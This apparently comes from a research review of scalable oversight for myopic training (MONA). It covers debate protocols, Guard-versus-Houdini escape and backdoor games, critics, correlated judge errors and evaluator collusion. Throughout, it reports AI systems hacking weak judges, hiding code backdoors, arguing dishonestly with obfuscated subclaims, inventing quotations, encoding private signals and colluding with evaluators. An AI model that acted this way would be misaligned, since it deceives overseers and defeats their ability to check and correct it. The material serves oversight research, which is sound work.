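The second reason is more serious for debate, because adding another debater doesn't help when neither can put the relevant fact into words. The best a debater could do is report that the move has, say, a 20% chance of failing. An overseer who relies on such numbers foresees the result without knowing how it comes about, which is how the overseer of the fraudulent companies went wrong.

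### Foresight from many small answers

Amplification can improve an overseer's foresight more safely than a bare forecast can. If the overseer of the fraudulent companies splits her question among assistants, one of them has to say who will buy from the companies, which is likely to expose the sham sales. This works only if she thinks to ask about buyers and the assistant answers honestly. An overseer who instead takes her ratings from a more powerful predictor has what Farquhar and colleagues call a principal-agent problem with it. MONA would keep the agent's plans understandable to the predictor, but she would have to trust the predictor to act in her interest.

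Splitting a question also multiplies the opportunities for error. If a rating needs 100 sub-answers, all of them must be right, and each is 99% reliable with independent errors, the chance that they are jointly right is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

Two rounds of splitting every question into ten already produce 100 sub-answers, and a third round produces 1,000.

| Reliability of each sub-answer | 10 needed | 100 needed | 1,000 needed |
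|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The overseer can get more reliable answers by asking each question three times and taking the majority answer. If assistants are 99% reliable and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000, and 100 such answers are all correct 97% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If all three copies always err together, 100 answers are all correct only 37% of the time, the same as without voting.

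The calculation also assumes the worst case, that one wrong answer ruins the rating. An error that raises the overseer's ratings of every option equally, such as an overestimate of next year's bookings, doesn't change their order. Some plans also tolerate more errors than others. If the hospital keeps a tested copy of the old database, several of the sub-answers can be wrong without much harm. A careful overseer should therefore prefer plans that don't need a hundred things to go right, because they are safer and she can judge them better.

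It is hard to tell whether assistance has improved an overseer's long-term foresight. Hubinger points out that models trained for approval may offer convincing ideas that turn out to be bad. People will notice the problem if the ideas fail quickly, but if the ideas take years to fail, people will be deciding whether to use the method while it still looks better than it is. Assistants may therefore become good at helping an overseer foresee consequences a week away, while nobody can check how much they help with consequences a year away.

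### How a critic exposes a misleading step

An overseer who hears from only one adviser has little defence when that adviser is wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which the language model GPT-4o judged claims about Covid and climate. Its judgments were more accurate after a consultant argued for the correct answer, and much less accurate after one argued confidently for the wrong answer. Adding a critic gives the judge a second adviser who has a reason to argue the other side.

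The critic doesn't have to make the whole action comprehensible. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2025) describes a debate over a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The change's author defends it by tracing the calculation. The critic then attacks a single line of that trace, where the code calls a library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system (a hospital's, for example) runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can check the version number in a minute without reading the program.

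*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) defines a debate's query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and finds that, in theory, this number is very small. But query complexity doesn't measure how hard the one decisive fact is to judge, or how hard it was for the critic to find.

#### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A critic can lose a debate even when it knows the argument is wrong. Beth Barnes described this problem of *obfuscated arguments* in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard subclaims, and both sides may know that one of these is false without being able to tell which.

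Suppose the agent defends the move to the new database with 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false. A critic who can challenge only one subclaim has a 1% chance of choosing the false one. The other 99% of the time, the challenged claim holds up and the judge becomes more confident in a bad plan. The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because a sound argument with 100 true subclaims looks the same.

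An earlier form of debate avoided the problem by making the debaters write out the entire argument in a form that people could check. The program's author would have to document how every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. That gives up the main advantage of debate, that the parties go into detail only at the point in dispute.

#### Prover-estimator debate

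Brown-Cohen and colleagues change who has to find the mistake:

1. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way, until it reaches a question that a person can judge.

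If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator wins. In the example, it can give each of the 100 subclaims a probability of 99%. The prover may object that a particular subclaim deserves more. The objection is correct 99 times in 100, but then the estimator was only 0.01 too low. In the remaining case the subclaim is false and the estimator was 0.99 too high. On average, the prover gains

$$0.99\times 0.01-0.01\times 0.99=0$$

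and has nothing to complain of. Yet the estimates are low enough to sink the argument. A hundred claims that are each 1% likely to be false can leave no chance at all that every one of them is true.

With the same estimates, a true argument that needs all 100 subclaims would also fail. The protocol therefore accepts a correct claim only if the prover can find a *stable* argument for it, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the subclaims' probabilities change slightly. For the database, a stable argument might rest on a hundred trial runs, none conclusive by itself, that together make success very likely even if a few were faulty.

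Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can always win. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even one that uses obfuscation, without needing much more computation than its opponent. The second result doesn't require stability, so instability reduces usefulness but not safety. The main theorem of an earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly. Three of the paper's six authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected definition.

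For an overseer this is a good tradeoff, similar to the one MONA already makes. Misleading steps get low ratings, and so do sound steps whose merits depend on a long, delicate chain of reasoning. Ngo's rocket, which needs the right nuts and bolts months ahead, doesn't depend on such a chain, because engineers add spare capacity and test each part, and these precautions also make an argument stable. The sound plans that do get low ratings are those that work only if everything goes exactly right.

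However, the theorems cover only yes-or-no questions for which people could check a full proof of either answer, piece by piece, if they had the time. When the overseer must rate the move, there may be no such proof of whether a database will serve a hospital well for ten years. The theorems also assume that training finds the best strategies for the game.

### Guards and Houdinis

Researchers have mostly tested these methods by letting a weak language model oversee a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models play four games. One side, the Guard, tries to maintain oversight, and the other, the Houdini, tries to defeat it. Each model got an Elo rating for either role. Elo is a scale from chess on which a difference in ratings gives the chance of winning:

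$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Here $E_G$ and $E_H$ are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini in the game. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins 1 game in 11. The researchers fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general Elo, taken from a public ranking of chatbots. They then used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini whose *general* Elo is 400 points higher than the Guard's.

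| Game | What the Houdini does | What the Guard does | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers and eliminates them | Finds out who it is | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer against another Houdini | Picks the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a malfunction in a program | Inspects the program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | Tries to prevent it | 9.4% |

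At this gap, the estimated judge in debate is right hardly more often than the 50% expected from flipping a coin, though debate still looks by far the best. The trend is more encouraging. On most of the question sets, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge.

In Backdoor Code, capability helped the attacker more than the Guard because more capable Houdinis more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors fooled the Guards no more often than those of weaker models. Even the strongest Houdinis did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest Guards, so the 10.0% figure is only as trustworthy as the fitted lines.

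Engels and colleagues also ask whether developers could cross a large gap in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply, as they do for sub-answers. To see the effect, take a Guard that has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and a target Houdini 800 points above it. (These numbers are invented, and a point of general Elo here adds a point in the game for both sides.)

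| Stages | Guard's advantage at each stage | Success of each stage | Success of all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | +200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | +300 | 85% | 27% |

A chain of four stages works best, because shorter chains leave too wide a gap between stages and longer ones accumulate small risks. Even so, it fails two times in three. That figure comes from multiplying the stages' chances of success, which assumes that the stages are independent, and the researchers acknowledge that real ones might not be. An overseer whose assistants were produced by such a chain is exposed to its chance of failure.

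### What a critic adds to a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured what a critic adds, whereas the games measured whether a weak overseer wins. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or to a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct after the proposer defended it, with or without a critic who also agreed or disagreed with it. The judge was scored by macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

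| Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone, proposer and judge | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2, not significant |

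According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic helped only when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. The gap in ability does not explain the pattern, since the third and fourth pairs have almost the same gap and the critic helped only one of them. When the gpt-oss judge had a critic, it treated the criticism as testimony to summarize and did its own checking in only 16–31% of its correct verdicts, compared with 67–82% without one.

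Where the critic helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. In training, this error matters more than rejecting correct ones, because approving a bad action reinforces it. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique changed almost nothing. The evidence covers only five pairs of models, so the two conditions are still a plausible hypothesis, but a developer can test both before relying on a critic.

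Debate may be the wrong format for very weak judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two models settle their disagreements step by step. The procedure beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but did worse by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones. Verifying an agreement is apparently easier for a weak judge than deciding between two sophisticated opponents. However, the procedure requires both models to be trying to reach the truth, since two models promoting the same wrong answer could agree on it.

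### Training against the critic

A critic that improves a judge's verdicts might still fail once an agent has practised against both, so the most relevant experiment is one that trained the agent. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. A frozen, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution's final answer was correct, and the solver's reward was the average of eight such verdicts. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, whose reward was one minus the solver's.

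Without a critic, the agent soon learned to hack the judge by writing commentary into its solutions that imitated the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones for much longer, and the agent's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
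|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the difference between the first and last rows. Two percentage points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop in time.

They also weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. The agent then hacked the judge faster, but letting the agent answer the critic made up for much of the loss. Elasky and colleagues found rebuttals useless, but they studied verdicts on finished solutions and did not train any model on those verdicts, so the two findings are compatible.

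The critic did not always argue honestly. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Instructing it to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because it was rewarded for objecting. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict it.

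In one of their preliminary results, critics that stayed frozen while the agent trained did no better than having no critic. This complicates MONA, because freezing the overseer is the simplest way to stop past results from corrupting her judgment, but at least her critics seem to need to keep learning to keep up with the agent.

### People with assistants

The sketch of debate for MONA has a human rater and a judge model that imitates her at scale, but the model may not be able to replace her. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested human and AI judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries, in a design meant to ensure that neither already knew the answers. Debate led the humans to correct their judgments, but not the weaker models. If this holds more generally, a judge model could copy a rater's choices in familiar cases but fail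 to copy them where a debate would have changed her mind.

Critiques can help people oversee a model that is better than they are at a task. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a small language model correctly answered 46% of a set of Chinese university entrance problems in mathematics, more than the human participants did alone. People who critiqued its answers were right 53% of the time, and people who critiqued its critiques of answers were right 56% of the time. An overseer with 56% accuracy would still reward many wrong answers.

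Assistance can also weaken the human contribution. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports on 35,613 judgments collected from 416 people on safety-related tasks. With AI assistance, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. If the assistant is right on ordinary steps and wrong on misleading ones, the overseer judges the harmless steps better but becomes less resistant to the few dangerous ones, and her average accuracy can hide this loss. Her confidence is not a reliable guide either, since the most confident judges of manipulated debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) were right less than half the time.

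Practice may help an overseer as much as AI assistance does. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which raters improved until the assistance no longer helped them. To keep an overseer ahead of an agent, developers may need assistants that teach her as well as ones that supply answers.

### Known answers and long-term effects

Almost all of these experiments used questions with known answers, since researchers need an answer key to score a judge. In MONA, the overseer must instead judge how useful a step will be later.

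| Experiment | What the overseer judged | Did a single action have later effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, in Engels and colleagues | Answers to general knowledge and reading questions | No |
| Backdoor Code, in Engels and colleagues | A program with a hidden malfunction | Yes, when somebody enters a certain input |
| Wargames, in Engels and colleagues | An AI's moves over five simulated months | Yes, but a third model made up the effects |
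| Elasky and colleagues | Solutions to programming problems and puzzles | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | Final answers to mathematics problems | No |

Backdoor Code comes closest to the overseer's task, because the Guard inspects one action and must recognize harm that will appear only afterwards. But it tests only resistance, because the Guard doesn't have to judge which of two honest programs will serve users better in a year. Wargames involves longer plans, but the Guard acts against the Houdini instead of rating its steps, and prompting a model to play at escaping is very different from training a model.

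Elasky and colleagues list long-term planning among the uses they hope for, but they did not test it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that rating single reasoning steps has worked mainly in mathematics and code, where steps often have verifiable answers. It also describes ranking debate and its rivals for agents in real use as premature. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

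The test-writing experiment from the MONA paper could provide a first direct test. Before the agent writes any program, two debaters would argue over which of two sets of tests is better, and a weaker model would choose one. The researchers' held-out tests would then show whether the chosen set leads to better programs. To measure resistance in the same setting, a variant could train one debater to argue as persuasively as it can for ten copies of a trivial test.

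## What AI assistance does to the overseer's independence

An assistant that forecasts well enough to judge long plans can usually forecast the agent's measured reward too. If the overseer bases her approval on that forecast, she brings back the rewards that myopic training was meant to cut off. Suppose the approval in the MONA objective is a perfect forecast of the rewards still to come:

$$r^{A}(s_i,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\,r_{i+1}+\gamma^{2}\,r_{i+2}+\dots+\gamma^{T-i}\,r_{T}\big]$$

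As Filan pointed out to Lindner, the agent then maximizes the same sum of rewards as in ordinary reinforcement learning. This approval still meets the test for outcome independence because the forecast is made before the events, but it rewards the same hacks as approval given after seeing the results.

### A market that prices the hack

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. If a contract pays $1, its price is an estimate of the event's probability. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an overseer who takes her ratings from such a market could unknowingly reward the hack in their loan experiment. They don't give prices, but we can infer them from the data.

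Suppose a contract pays $1 if the agent's loan decision matches the recorded answer. After a neutral summary, the agent can use only cash flow, which predicts 70% of the answers, so the contract is worth about $0.70. If the summary's tone reveals the applicant's nationality, the agent can be right nearly every time, and the contract is worth almost $1.00. The overseer reads a slanted summary that never mentions nationality, sees a price near $1.00, and approves. The price correctly forecasts that the decision will match the recorded answer, but that is the wrong thing for the overseer to rely on.

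Most traders don't need to notice the slant. A trader who does can buy a contract for $0.70 that she expects to pay $1.00, and with enough money she can keep buying until the price matches her forecast. She gains nothing by explaining her reason, and explaining it before she has finished buying would cost her money. The price therefore reflects her forecast but doesn't reveal her reason for it. Lindner told Filan that a market might still be safe if none of its participants thought of the hack, but that it might fail if some of them did.

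The agent doesn't have to plan any of this. Early in training, its decisions may respond only slightly to the tone of a summary, so a slanted summary might sell for $0.72, which is enough for MONA to reinforce the slant. Because the agent is rewarded for correct decisions in its second step, it learns to rely on tone more, and the price of slanted summaries rises further.

The overseer could give the market less weight. Suppose she would rate the neutral summary at 0.70 by herself and the slanted one at 0.65, because its tone seems a little odd. If the market price has weight $w$ in her approval, the slanted summary wins when

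$$0.65\,(1-w)+1.00\,w>0.70$$

which is true for any $w$ above about 14%. With less weight than that, the market can't make her approve of this hack, but it also adds little to her foresight about anything else.

### Asking for something other than the score

The overseer could have the market forecast a better outcome than the recorded answer. For example, a contract might pay $1 if a panel of loan officers studies the summary for a week and judges it fair. The panel could compare it with the summary of an application that differs only in nationality. Traders who notice the slant would then sell, and the price would fall. But if the agent could write a summary that fools the panel, good traders would foresee that too, and the price would be high.

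She could also ask a predictor for reasons and count only those she can check. Suppose an AI predictor gives the slanted summary a 98% chance of leading to a correct decision. When she asks why, it cites the applicant's income and expenses, which she confirms, but these justify an estimate of only 70%. If the predictor adds that the agent rejects applicants after a complaint about missing credit history, she can look at other applications and find that none contains a credit history. She then has grounds to rate the summary low. If it gives no further reason, she stays at 70% and decides against the slant because she slightly dislikes the tone.

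This rule reduces how much the overseer must trust the predictor, because a hidden reason no longer raises a rating. But it also makes her ignore correct forecasts that nobody can explain. In the loan data, a forecast above 70% is suspicious in itself, because the researchers built the data and know how much cash flow can predict. On most tasks nobody knows how high an honest forecast can go, so she can't tell from a high forecast alone that something may be wrong.

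### Evaluators that learned from outcomes

An *evaluator* here means any AI that supplies ratings or the judgments behind them. It may have learned from outcomes before the overseer starts using it. Developers often train language models on tasks with automatic scores, such as writing programs that pass tests. If a model learned during that training that easy tests lead to high scores, it may later rate easy tests highly, even though it never sees the results of the step it is rating.

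Freezing such an evaluator does not help, because it has already learned the preference. Hiding the current agent's results does not help either, because the preference came from another agent's results. The ban on ratings derived from outcomes clearly excludes a model trained only to predict final scores from unfinished episodes. The ban is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has learned from many kinds of data that its users can't inspect.

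Human experts also learn from outcomes, as a loan officer does from past loans, but few borrowers have practised on thousands of loan officers. A model that learned from another agent's scores may have learned from the cases in which that agent had found a flaw in the scoring.

Researchers could test this easily in the grid world with the camera, because the software for *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* lets them swap one source of approval for another. Heath labelled every hack correctly, but researchers could train evaluators on episodes in which a growing share of the hacks are mislabelled "success", and see at what share the agent starts to block the camera.

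### Errors that the agent and the evaluator share

The easiest evaluator to obtain is a copy of the agent, and the MONA language model experiments used frozen copies as raters. Sharing weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) makes the evaluator less independent of the agent. It may miss the same faults as the agent, or rate the agent's work too highly because the work resembles its own. But shared weights do not by themselves make a rating depend on later events.

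*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines *self-preference* as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight language models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge favoured its own answers, including judges whose answers were among the weakest. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Using a related model instead of an exact copy may not remove this bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that judges that handle both images and text preferred their relatives in 9 of 12 pairings of different Qwen models.

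Some of this apparent favouritism comes from ignorance. A model that gets a question wrong may choose its own wrong answer because it can't recognize the right one, and it might have chosen another model's wrong answer just as readily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) used such cases as a baseline. Against that baseline, only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant, although these accounted for 89.6% of the total probability that judges gave to self-preferring verdicts.

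This correction helps explain the judges' behavior, but it doesn't help an overseer much, because the agent gets approval for a wrong step whether the evaluator is biased toward work like its own or has the same gaps in knowledge as the agent.

An evaluator from another company may share that ignorance too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers and compared their errors. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91–93% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges are each wrong with probability $p$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both are wrong with probability

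$$p^2+\rho\,p\,(1-p)$$

With $p=0.08$ and $\rho=0.56$, the probability that both judges err is 4.8%, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. A second judge of this kind therefore repeats about 60% of the first one's errors. The small open-weight models tested, which anyone can download and run, were much less accurate, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of the leading models.

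| Second judge | Accuracy | Error correlation with a leading model | Leading model's errors it repeats | Leading model's correct verdicts it disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model from another company | 92% | 0.56 | 60% | 4% |
| Small open-weight model | 66% | 0.07 | 45% | 33% |

The last two columns are rough because they are derived from averages over several models. The small model catches more of the leading model's errors than a rival as capable as the leading model does, but it also produces many false alarms. It may be more useful to an overseer who can investigate disagreements, while the rival is better for one who has to accept the second judge's verdict.

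More judges help less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues' main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. If errors have average correlation $\rho$, then $n$ judges carry about as much independent evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $n=10$ and $\rho=0.206$ that is 3.5. This figure measures how much to trust an average of the judges' errors, and does not predict how often their majority vote is right. On the same questions as in the table, adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones doubled $n_{\text{eff}}$ from 1.88 to 3.83, but the three leading models from different companies still had the best majority vote, at 93.3%.

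The reason the errors coincide is unclear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors agree more when the models are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. Among leading models, however, Hossain and colleagues found that errors were correlated about as strongly between companies (0.42) as within one (0.40). *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of this. Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models were also correlated with those of models built specifically to make decisions.

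Like the debate experiments, these studies mostly had judges assess finished answers. Errors about a step's future usefulness might coincide more or less often than errors about finished answers. If the trend does carry over, overseers will come to depend most on AI evaluators when those evaluators are most likely to make the same mistakes as the agent.

A copy with the agent's *current* weights could also make the approval depend on outcomes again. Unlike a frozen model, it might be able to read the private code that the loan agent seems to have developed late in ordinary training. If asked, it could correctly predict that a summary in that code will be very useful to the agent, and MONA would then reinforce the code.

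#### Shared aims

A shared error is a mistake that the evaluator would correct if it knew better. In *collusion*, the evaluator approves of a step because it serves an aim that the evaluator and the agent share but the overseer doesn't. The evaluator and the agent don't need to exchange messages to collude. If they are copies with the same aim, each may recognize from the step itself what the other would want.

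Tests with known answers can reveal an evaluator's errors but may not reveal collusion, since a colluding evaluator could answer them correctly. Developers can make collusion harder by taking the evaluator from a different source than the agent, or by rewarding a critic for exposing the agent's faults. Rewarding the critic works only if its behaviour follows its rewards, which MONA also assumes of the agent.

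### Training the evaluator together with the agent

A frozen evaluator falls behind an improving agent, so developers might want to let the evaluator learn too. A commenter on the MONA team's blog post proposed a version of this in which a weaker, trusted model makes the decisions and a stronger, untrusted model advises it. Training rewards the stronger model only if the weaker one approves of the advice, while the weaker model may learn over time which ideas work.

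According to the first reply, if developers train the weaker model to succeed at the task, it learns to accept whatever the stronger one suggests and no longer restrains it. The writer called this "pretty fatal". If developers don't train the weaker model, the method probably loses much of what reinforcement learning offers, though the writer was less sure of this.

The proposer answered that if the weaker model accepted everything, it would give every suggestion the highest score. The weaker model's success is not one of the stronger model's goals, so the stronger model would have no reason to offer ideas that work rather than impressive nonsense. The weaker model would therefore do better to reward only ideas it understands.

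This answer is right about a model that accepts everything, but learning from results would make the weaker model selective. It would learn to reject the nonsense, which fails, and to accept a hack, which scores well. Suppose the stronger model can make four suggestions. (The numbers are invented.)

| Suggestion | True value | Measured reward | Rating by a frozen evaluator | Rating after full training on results |
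|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good plan the evaluator understands | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| An excellent plan it can't follow | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Impressive nonsense | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A hack it can't follow | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With a frozen evaluator, the stronger model learns to suggest the good plan, so the pair misses the excellent plan but also avoids the hack. After full training, the stronger model suggests the hack and the weaker one carries it out. Another reply described this end point as the stronger model suggesting exactly the actions that maximize reward and the weaker one following those suggestions exactly. The same writer added that if the weaker model never learns, the arrangement is essentially MONA.

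The proposer accepted this as the limit of unrestricted training but hoped to stop well short of it. An evaluator with little reinforcement learning would remain more "human-like", so it would choose ideas that people find brilliant once they see them rather than ideas that merely turn out to work. The table gives this hope some support. If each rating moves steadily from the frozen value to the trained one, the excellent plan is rated highest between 50% and 67% of the way, and the hack is rated highest after that. But developers could find this range only if they already knew about the hack, and if the hack looked a little better to the frozen evaluator, the range would disappear.

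Those who replied similarly objected that a small amount of training gives no guarantee about what the pair will do. They granted that it is safer than a lot of training, but "not a lot safer", and asked for a theoretical reason to expect safety. The proposer admitted that the argument depends heavily on the reason for trusting the weaker model, and came to see the idea as a possible backup if MONA is too weak. It would be most useful where good ideas are hard to evaluate but still easier to evaluate than to invent. If they are easy to evaluate, a frozen evaluator is enough, and if they are harder to evaluate than to invent, neither method helps.

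### Who checks the evaluator?

MONA trains an agent to follow plans that make sense to its overseer. If the overseer is an AI with bad aims, the agent learns plans that suit those aims, and the more accurately the overseer judges plans, the worse the result. Developers who rely on an AI to evaluate plans therefore have to trust its aims as well as its judgment. They could ask a second AI to check the first, but then they need a reason to trust the second.

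People could stop this regress by checking a sample themselves. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure the judges' accuracy and find the errors they share. In one test, they used 100 such examples to choose between ways of combining votes. Checking a sample works only if people know the right answers and the sample resembles the cases that matter. Developers would need about 3,000 examples to have a 95% chance of including a trick that appears in one action in a thousand. Even a large sample provides little evidence about the aims of an evaluator that can tell when people are checking it.

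Some checks on AI judges work without known answers. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works out which levels of accuracy are consistent with the judges' votes, even when their errors are correlated. For example, suppose two judges disagree on 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions. One of them is wrong each time they disagree, so at least one made 20 or more errors and is at most 80% accurate. The check assumes only that every question has one correct answer. But it doesn't flag two judges who always agree, and copies that share an error or an aim will tend to agree.

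The regress could also end with a person, with each model in a chain helping her oversee a slightly stronger one. The chain has to succeed at every stage, and each model has to keep the aims of the one before it. Alternatively, developers could end the regress with a model they consider too weak to pursue hidden aims of its own. They would need evidence that it is too weak, and the agent must not be able to mislead it. Such a model may also fail to see the value of the agent's best plans.
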